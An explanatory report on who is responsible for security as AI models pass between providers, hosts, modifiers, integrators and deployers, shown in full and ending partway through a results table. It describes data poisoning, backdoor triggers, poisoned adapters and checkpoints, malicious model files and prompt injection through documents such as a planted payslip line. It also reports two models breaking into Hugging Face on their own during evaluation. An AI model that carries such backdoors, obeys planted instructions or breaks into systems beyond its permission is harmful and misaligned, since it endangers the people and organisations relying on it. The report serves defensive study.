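# Who is responsible for security when AI models pass from one company to another

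## The parties, the stages and the terms

An AI model is a large file of numbers that software uses to turn an input, such as a question or a loan application, into an output. Often one company trains the model, a second adapts it to a line of business, a third builds software around it and a fourth uses that software. Brown (2023) points out in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that even a system built in-house may depend on a network of outside contributors. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term "algorithmic supply chain" for a group of actors, linked by flows of data, who jointly produce what a system does. The security problem is that any of these actors, or any of their suppliers, can let someone tamper with the system in a way the others cannot see.

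For example, a bank might want help with loan applications. A provider has released an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, so anyone can download the model's numbers and change them. A second company re-tunes the model by training it further on 10 million tokens of loan files (roughly 7.5 million English words, since a token is a word or a piece of one). A third company builds the re-tuned model into an agent, a program that reads an application, looks up the applicant's records and recommends or makes a decision. The bank runs the agent on its own customers' applications.

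| Party | What it does | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains a model and releases it to others, as downloadable weights or as a paid service | Releases the 8-billion-parameter model |
| Host | Stores, distributes or serves models that others made | Runs the model hub where the second company finds the download |
| Modifier | Changes the weights of a model that someone else made | Re-tunes the model on loan files |
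| Integrator | Builds a model into an application or agent without changing its weights | Builds the loan-assessment agent |
| Deployer | Runs the finished system in its own work | The bank |

Authors use different names for the parties, which causes confusion when two contracts or two laws apply together. According to *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a deployer that fine-tunes a model is acting as a downstream developer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the modifier or integrator and "user" for an organisation like the bank. One company can also hold several roles. If the bank re-tuned the model itself, it would be both modifier and deployer.

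### What passes at each hand-over

To build a model, the provider first gathers text from the web, licenses archives, pays contractors to write and label examples, and generates more text with existing models. The training team usually receives the dataset without a dependable account of where each record came from. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), lists outsourced data collection and labelling among the "grey zones" of the chain. Outsourcing can obscure the source and quality of the data, and errors become hard to trace once the data has gone into a model. Documentation helps only if the reader can interpret it. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) describes a student building cancer-detection software who could not judge the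 limits of his X-ray images because he did not know how the machine produced them.

Pre-training, the first and largest training run, uses the dataset to set the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters. A toy credit model might have two weights: score = 2 × years in the current job − 3 × missed payments. An applicant with five years in the job and two missed payments scores 4. Training would adjust the 2 and the 3 until the scores matched known outcomes. The model in the loan case has 8 billion weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. The pre-training team passes on a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Nobody can recover the training documents just by reading the weights, and no single weight stands for a rule such as "refuse applicants with missed payments".

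Post-training is all the training the provider does after the large run. It can use example answers, people's preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The resulting file is the same size but contains different numbers. The post-training team inherits any effects the earlier data had on the model, and it adds data suppliers of its own.

At release the provider passes the weights to a host, usually with a licence and a model card (a short description of the model's training and intended use). The modifier then has every weight but cannot see the training data, the checkpoints the provider discarded or the tests it chose not to publish. A customer of a paid service gets even less, since the weights never leave the provider's servers and the provider can update the model at any time. Cobbe and colleagues wrote mainly about such services. Their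 point that customers lack access to the model itself applies less well to open-weight models, but customers of both kinds often lack information about training, testing and validation. Providers can lack information too, since the provider of an open-weight model may never learn that anyone has used it to judge loans.

The modifier can re-tune the model by changing all of its weights or by training an adapter, a small file of extra weights that loads alongside the original. A single table of weights in a model of this size might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. A common type of adapter leaves that table unchanged and stores two smaller tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the full count. The software multiplies the two smaller tables together and adds the product to the original, which can shift every entry. The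 integrator receives the adapter or a complete new set of weights. It probably does not receive the loan files, which contain confidential customer records, and it knows the base model only through what the modifier chooses to share.

Integration changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The integrator writes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any user's input), connects databases and tools, and sets filters. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt and can see only the one it wrote. The bank receives a working application built from a prompt, an adapter, a base model and several datasets, but it can't inspect any of these unless someone agreed in advance to show them.

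Once a model is in use, information should flow back to the companies that supplied it. NTIA recommends that developers tell deployers about intended uses, and that deployers tell developers about refinements and actual effects. The bank is the party most likely to notice that certain loans keep going bad, but it may have no contract with the modifier and no contact with the provider.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

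Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Suppose the loan files average 2,000 tokens, which makes 5,000 files. An attacker inside the company that supplies them adds 50 more, in which applicants with long strings of missed payments are labelled "approve". A model re-tuned on this set may approve more such applicants in general. If the shift is large, an ordinary test on past applications will reveal it.

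A backdoor is harder to find. Suppose the attacker writes the same invented employer, "Harbour Lane Holdings", into all 50 files, and no genuine file contains the name. Re-tuning may then teach the agent to approve applicants with bad credit only when their files contain that name. The name is the trigger, and the backdoor is the hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. The bank could run 1,000 past applications through the agent and find nothing wrong, because none of them contains the name. The numbers are only illustrative, and whether 50 files are enough would need to be tested.

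Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the hidden behaviour appears. If the agent approves 90 out of 100 bad applications that name the false employer, with one try each, the rate is 90%. An attacker who can submit each application ten times may get more of them approved, so the rate is hard to interpret without the number of tries.

Attackers can also manipulate the weights directly, according to Plexal and GCSCC. All of these attacks look alike to the bank. A bad approval might come from the provider's data, the modifier's loan files, a swapped adapter, the integrator's prompt, or an ordinary error by a model that no one tampered with.

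### Accountability, responsibility and liability

People often use "responsible", "accountable" and "liable" loosely, but dividing security work requires distinguishing them. The responsible party does the work. In the loan case, the modifier's data team screens the loan files. The accountable party answers for the result. The modifier as a company, for example, might promise the integrator that the files are clean. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and it may fall on a party that neither did the work nor agreed to answer for it. The bank might have to compensate someone for a decision that went wrong because of files it never saw.

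Cobbe and colleagues treat accountability as a mechanism in which an actor gives an account of its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, a court or a customer with a contract, and the forum can impose consequences. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, take the same idea from the political scientist Mark Bovens and derive four things that any arrangement has to specify: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. "The vendor is responsible for model security" specifies who is accountable and only partly for what, and it omits the other two. "The modifier answers to the integrator for the contents of the loan files, at delivery and after any incident" specifies all four. Cooper and colleagues add that the accountable party need not have caused the harm. A forum may choose it for its money, position or ability to explain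 what happened.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands" in computing in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she co-wrote, revisits it. When many people contribute to a harmful outcome, the person nearest the accident is often not the one who made the decision behind it. Machine learning adds another layer to the problem because a base model, already the work of many people, becomes one component of another product that many people build. It is hard to establish who is responsible because the faulty step could be anywhere in the chain. Accountability also suffers because a regulator or customer cannot demand an explanation from a party it has never heard of.

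Another obstacle to liability is what Nissenbaum called ownership without liability, where software companies use their terms of service to keep the rights to a product and disclaim liability for the harm it causes. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which every participant can plausibly pass the blame along and few keep records good enough to contradict them. Merging the whole chain into one company would not solve this. *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts failures of AI accountability into nine categories, and includes the dilution of responsibility between teams and management levels within a single organisation.

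Cooper and colleagues call tracing harms through reused models "an addressable technical challenge" rather than a limit on what anyone can know. That seems right, but the tracing depends on someone having kept the records.

### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a party cannot see who else is involved. A party generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but may not know who is involved beyond that. For example, the bank knows the integrator and may know the modifier's name. The provider is one step beyond the modifier, and the contractor who labelled the provider's data is further still.

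Cobbe and colleagues conclude from this that risk management is arguably the wrong basis for regulating these systems. Assessing a system's risks requires knowing how it was made, which the provider knows, and how it will be used, which the bank knows. In many chains, no party knows or controls enough of both to do the assessment reliably. The argument does not require so strong a conclusion, because a horizon depends on what parties tell each other, and a contract or a signed record can move it. The paper itself calls for measures to widen the horizon, though it offers no concrete ones. Its conclusion also rests on analysis of how such services work, not on a measurement of what companies know.

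Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI practitioners: employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven open-source contributors. Most accepted that AI systems could do harm, and most thought preventing it was someone else's job. One participant, who worked on general-purpose tools, compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer's pipe ends up as a gun barrel: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer who assembled translation demos from existing components said the client who deploys the service was ultimately responsible. Further down the chain, a technical lead building virtual-reality products worried about depending on Facebook's platform, and was glad that programme managers kept him away from customers. Widder and Nafus found that even people at the most downstream point placed responsibility elsewhere.

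*AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (Widder, 2023) traces this attitude to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that a programmer can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large systems possible but, in the paper's account, it also breaks up the knowledge people need to take responsibility. The interviews were about ethics, bias and misuse, with little on sabotage, and they cannot show how common the attitude is because there were only 27 participants, some recruited through the researchers' own contacts. While filling in a privacy questionnaire that included questions about how his project secured its stored data, one participant said that engineering teams do not know such things because IT support handles them. If a modifier's engineers do not know who can write to the folder of loan files, they cannot tell the integrator.

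Reed and colleagues, writing with funding from Microsoft, propose dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while keeping regulated firms such as banks primarily responsible. Regulators hold these firms answerable for AI systems even when the risks arose elsewhere. A firm may be unaware of such a risk because a supplier kept it confidential, because the supplier did not know about it, or because it arose only when several suppliers' parts were combined.

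In the loan case, if the 50 poisoned files came from a data supplier, the supplier contributed most directly. The modifier knew where the files came from and decided whether to use them. The integrator controlled whether the agent could approve a loan without a person. The bank could have limited the loss by capping the amount the agent could approve. Each of the four criteria points to a different company, and Reed and colleagues do not say how to weigh them. The principle does rule out leaving all the responsibility with the bank, and it gives each party something specific to do.

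### How much of the chain organisations can see

In a multiple-choice survey that Plexal and GCSCC ran before a workshop in September 2025, 78% of respondents said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. This is one of the few figures on the subject. Eighteen people from 13 organisations completed the survey, so the 78% is probably 14 people.

The survey is very thin evidence. Even a random sample of 18 would leave the true share anywhere from about 55% to 91% at 95% confidence, and this sample was not random. The respondents came from an event about AI security, from organisations such as Microsoft, Cisco, BAE Systems and Lloyds Banking Group, and some shared an employer. They may see more of their supply chains than most organisations do, or they may be more willing to admit to gaps. "Limited or partial" is also a broad category that covers both companies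 with one blind spot and companies that see almost nothing. The survey makes it plausible that gaps exist even among organisations that care about the subject, but it does not show how common the gaps are elsewhere or which hand-overs cause them.

In a much larger study, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues collected more than 13,000 public documents about 36 model providers and used a language model to extract every relationship the documents reported: who supplies, funds, owns or works with whom. The documents named about 9,700 organisations. Among companies with established ties, the best-connected tenth held 80% of the reported relationships. For ties concerning models, which involved 1,204 companies, the figure was 85%. These ties were as concentrated as if about 28 companies held equal shares of them. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Anthropic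 were the most central companies.

Tampering at one of the central companies could affect a great many customers, and a good check there would protect just as many. The map also shows indirect routes to a model that would not appear on a customer list. In one entry, ByteDance gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service, so a host sits between the provider and the company using the model.

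The extraction looks sound. Cen and colleagues checked 50 random relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in full. They could not check the sources for four others, and one entry had the wrong status. The coverage is weaker. The map counts reported relationships, not market share, and some of the concentration around the 36 large providers comes from starting the search with them. Private contracts are missing altogether. A small company that re-tunes open-weight models for regional banks may never appear in a press release or news story, and would then be missing from the map.

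## Finding the points where a model can be tampered with

An attacker can tamper with a model by hiding malicious code in its files or by poisoning its weights to change how it behaves. In its work on detecting backdoored language models, Microsoft (2026) treats malicious code as the more familiar problem. An attacker puts malware into a model file or its metadata, and the malware runs as soon as someone loads the file. Malware scanners look for this code, but they can't detect poisoned weights because these are stored as ordinary numbers, like any other weights.

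In the loan case, malware in the downloaded model could copy customer records off the modifier's server on the first day. A backdoor in the same file would pass every malware scan and have no effect until a loan application mentioned Harbour Lane Holdings.

*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no scanner can detect learned behaviour, because a hidden rule in the weights looks like any other ability until its trigger appears. This is true of the scanners that hubs use now, but it may not remain true. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), advanced AI agents could find the anomalous edits in a tampered model's weights. Those edits touched fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up each layer of a model. Re-tuning makes slight changes to millions of weights, and a backdoor spread across that many may be much harder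 to find. For now, a buyer can treat a clean malware scan as evidence about the code in the files, but not about the model's behaviour.

### Training data

The earliest point where an attacker can tamper with a model is the public web, by publishing pages that the provider's crawler will collect. This doesn't require breaking into anything. If the pages' effect on the base model survives later training, it passes to everyone who builds on that model. Two demonstrations show that small quantities can be enough. The AI company Anthropic found that a few hundred planted documents worked about equally well on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of a training corpus and got a 4-billion-parameter agent to run the attacker's commands in about 92% of tests that included the trigger. Only the provider could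 find the planted pages or filter them out, because only the provider holds the corpus.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and seven agencies from other countries state in joint guidance that adversaries are already poisoning training data. They refer to research in which several organisations had been victims, but they name no organisation or model, so the claim is hard to assess.

Bought or crowd-sourced data gives an attacker more control. Someone who labels examples for a contractor, or can write to the supplier's storage, can choose both the question and the answer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a demonstration in which 100 poisoned examples let a trigger phrase manipulate a model's predictions on other tasks. That would be 2% of the loan modifier's 5,000 files.

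The modifier can read the files it buys, and the agencies advise keeping outside data in quarantine until someone has tested it. But testing a dataset by itself can miss harm that appears only when it is mixed with other data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, re-tuned a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned responses (broadly, ones that show harmful aims) about 7% of the time, much as it had before re-tuning. When the poisoned examples made up only 20% of a larger set, and the rest were clean examples with a normal instruction, the rate under the special instruction rose to 16%, while the rate under a normal instruction stayed the same.

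The researchers' explanation is that the special instruction accompanies every example in the poisoned set, so nothing in that set links the bad behaviour to the instruction rather than to the task. Adding clean examples provides the contrast that makes the instruction a trigger. The models were small, the researchers built the datasets for the purpose, and at 16% the attack was far from dependable. Still, a supplier cannot show that its data is harmless just by training a model on it. The modifier may be the only party that holds the final mixture, in which case nobody else can test it.

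Preference data could be even harder to inspect. Each record holds a question, two answers and a mark showing which answer the rater preferred. A dishonest rater could tamper with the data without writing anything, by marking the lenient answer as better whenever an applicant worked for a certain real employer. A filter that looks for strange text would find nothing, because every sentence in the dataset would be genuine. The contractor could catch this by sending the same pairs to several raters and looking for one whose choices differ from the rest on particular cases. A provider that buys only the final marks cannot make that comparison, so it would need to ask for each rater's choices.

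### Training code and packages

Training a model requires a lot of outside software, and an attacker who can publish a package under the right name can run code on the training machine. In December 2022, someone did this to users of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models. The preview version of PyTorch depended on a package called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own server. The attacker uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI, the public index of Python software, and the standard installer installed the public copy instead. People who used that installer to get the preview version on Linux between 25 and 30 December also got a program that sent files and system information from their machines to the attacker.

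A similar attack hit a tool for integrators in November 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two malicious releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package on PyPI stole credentials for Azure, Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions, which are services for running and building software. The theft took place whenever Python started, even if the developer had installed the package but never used it. The cyber agencies describe a 2024 case in which a compromised AI library installed cryptocurrency-mining malware.

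All three were real attacks that targeted files, passwords and computing power. Code with that much access could also change the training data or the weights. Stolen credentials for a build system could let the attacker return later to make those changes. The loan modifier could end up with a poisoned model even if every file in its dataset was clean.

A package's maintainers can protect their accounts and reserve the names they depend on. The company training the model can install specific versions from its own checked copies instead of downloading whatever version is current on the public index. Its security team may also notice a training machine sending data to an unfamiliar address.

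### Checkpoints and adapters

An attacker can tamper with a model by changing a checkpoint, without touching the training data. They need write access to the training team's saved copies, or some way to get others to download an altered copy. Microsoft turned a capable agent model into a sleeper agent (a backdoored model) by editing fewer than ten neurons. If each neuron takes 4,096 inputs, ten neurons have 40,960 incoming weights, about 0.0005% of the 8 billion in the loan model.

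Two days after that work appeared, Microsoft's security researchers and its red team (staff who attack systems to test them) published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026). It describes how attackers can use poisoned checkpoints and post-training datasets to hijack coding agents and run their own code on someone else's computer (remote code execution). A coding agent is an attractive target because it already has permission to run commands.

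A modifier can detect a swapped checkpoint if the provider publishes a checksum, a short value that is calculated from the file and changes if the file does. The checksum doesn't help if someone altered the weights before the provider calculated it. In that case only the provider, which has the earlier checkpoints, can look for an unexplained change.

Adapters take fewer resources to make and are easier to share. Red Hat (2026) describes a 35-megabyte adapter with a hidden standing instruction, made with one graphics processor and 270 training examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports a backdoor in an adapter for a small model that detects attacks on other models. The model stayed accurate on normal inputs. The trigger was a reference to one of the numbered documents that define internet standards, but the backdoor responded to references to any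 of them. An adapter with "Harbour Lane Holdings" as its trigger might likewise respond to similar names, which would make the backdoor slightly easier to discover by accident.

Patrik Mada of the security company AISLE ran a more detailed demonstration in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. Mada trained an adapter to repair security flaws in code for each of five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. Most runs used 2,500 examples, of which 802 were repairs to the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) with one extra, harmless line added as a marker. The rest were normal repairs, including 787 to similar code from other projects, so that the adapter would respond specifically to Linux.

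Mada then gave each model 941 test prompts. The marker appeared in all 613 Linux repairs and in none of the other 328, and the repairs were correct. Computing cost about $30, and training took from 14 minutes to a few hours. The trigger was the project the code came from, so there was no secret word to search for.

The result is strong, but the test was fairly easy. The 463 Linux prompts with unseen files used only four files. The two sample repairs pair a real Linux file path with a short invented function, so the models may have needed only the path. Finding no markers in 328 other prompts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. Mada does not state how many tries each prompt got. AISLE sells a product that competes with downloaded models, though that does not affect the counts.

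In a July 2026 demonstration that got more attention, Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model for less than $100 in about an hour, according to Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026). That cost is plausible, since Mada paid less. Paxton-Fear lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep, according to TechNews' Chinese-language article *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that the attack used ten malicious training examples and resulted in remote code execution. The figure of ten is second-hand and means little without the size of the whole training set and the attack success rate.

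Mada and Paxton-Fear both controlled the training. Of Mada's training examples, 32% were poisoned, and a dishonest data supplier could hardly get that many past a buyer who read the files. The cost also covers only making the poisoned model, and the attacker still has to get a company to use it.

### Merged and converted files

An unmerged adapter is a separate file that someone can ask about. Merging adds its numbers to the base model's weights and leaves a single set of weights. In the toy credit model from earlier, score = 2 × years in the job − 3 × missed payments. If an adapter adds 0.5 to the first weight and 2.9 to the second, the merged model has weights of 2.5 and −0.1, and an applicant with five years in the job and two missed payments scores 12.3 instead of 4. Someone who receives only the merged file cannot tell that there was an adapter, unless they also have the original model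 and can subtract its weights to recover the change.

Conversion makes the subtraction less exact. Companies often store weights with less precision so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. Going from two bytes to half a byte per weight shrinks the loan model from 16 gigabytes to 4, but rounds nearly every weight. It also changes the checksum even if nobody has tampered with the model, so the buyer can no longer check it against the provider's.

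Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* lists training, re-tuning and conversion as points where backdoors enter. In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Chaos Labs backdoored a small open model by training an adapter for it and then merging the adapter. *Model-as-a-Trojan* says that backdoored adapters can spread when people merge them into new models and upload the results.

Altered models are common. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on the hub Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has changed the weights so the model rarely refuses requests. Most come from individuals, and some have millions of downloads. There is no evidence that these models contain backdoors, but their weights all differ from the originals on purpose, so a difference would not alert anyone to a backdoor. Whoever merges or converts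 a model is best placed to prevent tampering, and a customer can protect itself by getting the original and converting it in-house.

### Hub accounts and model names

Attackers usually have to put a poisoned file where people look for models, under a trusted name. They can steal the password to a real author's account or register a name that looks like the author's. In PoisonGPT, researchers uploaded a tampered model to a public hub. It gave false answers on selected topics and otherwise looked like the genuine one. The researchers did this to demonstrate the risk, though Mada cites it as a real-world incident.

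When an author leaves a hub, someone else may be able to register the old name, and software that fetches models by name will then fetch the new owner's files. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks demonstrated this in 2025 against the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms.

A distributor can supply a tampered file even when the original publisher's copy is clean, as an attack in October 2026 showed. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), the code editor Cursor offered a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in its marketplace for about 11 hours. An Anthropic employee said the copies on Anthropic's official channels were fine. The extension was not a model, but companies get models through intermediaries in much the same way.

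Someone who breaks into the hub itself would not need an author's password to tamper with a model. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face on their own in July 2026 while OpenAI was evaluating them. A breach does not by itself mean that anyone altered a hosted model, but it does mean companies should not treat the hub's copy as the only record of what a model's weights should be.

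The host can do the most here, by protecting accounts and refusing to reissue old names. The original author may notice a copycat. A modifier can download one exact version of a model and compare its checksum with the one on the provider's own site, which would expose a swap even if the name had not changed.

### Code that runs when a file loads

Some model files can contain code as well as numbers. The best-known example is pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, which can include commands that run when a program loads the file. An attacker needs only an account on a model hub and someone who will download the file and load it. The commands can compromise the computer that loads it even if the model's weights are sound.

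Attackers have done this in practice. *Model-as-a-Trojan* cites malicious pickle files that security researchers found on public hubs in 2024, and the cyber agencies cite 2025 research in which such files kept getting past the hubs' security checks. So a scanner can find malicious code but will sometimes miss it. Newer formats such as safetensors store only numbers, and both the host and the modifier can require them. The agencies say these formats rarely have significant downsides.

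A safe format protects only the file that uses it, and many models come with separate program files that the modifier has to run. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) shows how malicious code in those files can steal secrets from a modifier that trains on its own machines. The code searches the private training data for random-looking strings, such as passwords and access keys, and makes the model memorise them so that the attacker can extract them later with a trigger. The loan modifier could therefore leak secrets from its files by shipping the model, even if the files themselves never left the building.

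According to the agencies, attackers can also store pieces of malware in the weights or metadata for other code to reassemble later. Antivirus software often doesn't scan there. A model scanner might find the pieces because, unlike a learned backdoor, they are still ordinary malware.

### Serving hardware

A model whose stored files are intact can still behave badly on a compromised machine. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) covers an October 2026 report on this risk by the security firm Eclypsium. An intruder who controls the operating system, graphics drivers or firmware (the low-level software built into hardware) could alter the model's weights in memory while it runs. Eclypsium's examples include making a model recommend an unsafe software package or write a particular kind of insecure code.

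Eclypsium has also described flaws in NVIDIA's DGX servers, which many companies use for AI. Each server contains a small separate computer that lets administrators manage the server remotely. Eclypsium warns that an attacker could plant a lasting backdoor in that computer's firmware and then control the models and training data on the server. Eclypsium sells hardware checks, and it is describing what an intruder could do, not reporting actual attacks. Its reasoning is sound, though, because someone with that much control of a server can change anything on it.

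A checksum on the stored file would not reveal the change, because the file stays the same. Whoever operates the servers has to prevent it, and that may be a cloud host, the integrator or the bank. The agencies recommend hardware that accepts only signed firmware and a separate network for managing the machines. A customer of a paid service can check almost none of this itself, though it might notice that the same model gives different answers on two servers.

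### Documents the finished system reads

An agent also reads text that wasn't in its training data. If some of that text looks like an instruction, the agent may obey it, a problem known as prompt injection. In the loan case, an applicant could upload a payslip with a line telling the agent to ignore missed payments. The attacker only needs to be able to apply for a loan, and the model's weights don't change.

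The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* demonstrates an attack on coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. A user asked the agent to review third-party software for security flaws, and text planted in that software led the agent to run the attacker's code on the user's computer. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) covers "skills", downloadable packages that tell a coding agent how to do a task. Agents may copy malicious examples from a skill's documentation into their own code and then run it. The study assumes the agent has already chosen the poisoned skill, so it cannot show how often agents would choose one.

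There has been at least one real-world attempt. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports that the security company Forever Security found an instruction file in a Downloads folder that was designed to make OpenAI's coding agent install a malicious package.

The integrator decides what the agent may read and what it can do without a person's approval, so the integrator is responsible for most of the prevention. The bank has the applications and the logs, and is most likely to notice a strange approval. The model provider can train a model to resist planted instructions, but it can't control what a bank's customers upload.

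### The agencies' six components

The national cyber agencies divide the AI supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Most of the entry points fit these categories. Web, bought and preference data count as training data; checkpoints, adapters and merged files as models; packages as software; and hubs as third-party services. The agencies classify code that runs when a model is loaded under models, although the defences against it are mostly those of ordinary software security. They discuss infrastructure and hardware together.

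Documents that the finished system reads fit the guidance's categories least well. A bank that took "data" to mean training data would overlook documents such as the payslip, even though the guidance lists knowledge bases under data and warns that a model can treat part of its data as an instruction.

The six components make a good checklist for questioning a supplier, since the agencies provide a question for nearly every risk. They are less useful for dividing up the work, because one component can pass through several companies. "How do you ensure your model has not been maliciously modified?" is a reasonable question for the provider, the host, the modifier and the integrator, and each could answer truthfully for its own part and still leave a gap between them. The table below is organized by entry point instead.

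| Entry point | What an attacker needs | What changes | Who could notice | Who could prevent it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web data | Pages that a crawler will collect | Base model's behaviour | Provider | Provider | Demonstrations; agencies report unnamed attacks |
| Bought or crowd-sourced data | A labelling job or access to a supplier's storage | Behaviour of the model trained on it | Whoever trains on the final mixture | Supplier; buyer | Demonstrations |
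| Preference data | A rating job | Which answers the model favours | Contractor that can compare raters | Contractor; provider | Inferred from other kinds of training data |
| Training code and packages | A trusted package name or a maintainer's account | The training machine, and possibly data or weights | Maintainers; trainer's security team | Maintainers; the company that installs the package | Attacks in the wild |
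| Checkpoints | Write access to storage, or a convincing altered copy | Weights | Provider; modifier with a checksum | Provider; host | Demonstrations |
| Adapters | One graphics processor and a user who downloads the result | Behaviour when the adapter is loaded | Modifier; integrator | Whoever makes or selects the adapter | Demonstrations |
| Merged or converted files | A role in merging or converting, or a popular upload | Weights, with no separate trace of the change | Someone who has the original | The party that merges or converts | Demonstration |
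| Hub accounts and model names | A stolen password, or a similar or abandoned name | Which file people download | Host; original author | Host; modifier that checks exact versions | Demonstrations on hubs; an attack on an extension marketplace |
| Code that runs on loading | A hub account | The computer that loads the file | Host and modifier, with scanners | Host; modifier | Attacks in the wild |
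| Serving hardware | Control of firmware, drivers or the operating system | The running copy of the model | Server operator | Server operator; hardware maker | Warnings from a security vendor |
| Documents the system reads | The ability to submit or publish text | The agent's actions, with no change to the weights | Deployer; integrator | Integrator | Demonstrations; one attempt in the wild |

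## Judging what a re-tuned model inherits from earlier stages

A re-tuned model may still contain whatever an attacker taught the base model, even if the company that re-tunes the loan model reads all 5,000 of its loan files and finds every one genuine. The company started from someone else's weights, and re-tuning doesn't reliably remove backdoors from them. In experiments, re-tuning on clean data has removed some backdoors, left others almost unchanged and even activated some. Neither the company nor the bank can therefore conclude that the model is safe just because the loan files are genuine.

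### How little poison a base model needs

The finding that a few hundred planted documents can be enough comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each poisoned document had a passage of normal text, then a trigger word and several hundred random tokens, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

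The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a piece of text is. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a share more than 20 times smaller.

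Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they re-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. The attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The loan modifier therefore can't count on making 50 bad files harmless by buying ten times as many good ones.

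The study only briefly covers whether backdoors survive further training. The researchers planted a backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German, then kept training the model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the training data. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier evidence on that question as inconclusive. A modifier often downloads a model that has already been through post-training and then trains it again.

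### From poisoned web text to a working agent

Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested directly whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive later training. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison (about 100 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 short documents).

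Every training stage after pre-training was clean. The team trained each model on about 144,000 example answers, then trained it to prefer the safer answer in each of 9,369 pairs, and finally used reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. Each model became an agent that turns a user's request into computer commands.

The hidden behaviour was a single command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so the model only has to learn one fixed line of text. The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which stood in for the name of a target company. Staff at that company would type such paths during ordinary work, so the attacker wouldn't need to send the agent anything.

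The table gives the results after all the clean training. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

| Parameters | Success in at least one of 32 tries | Success in a single try |
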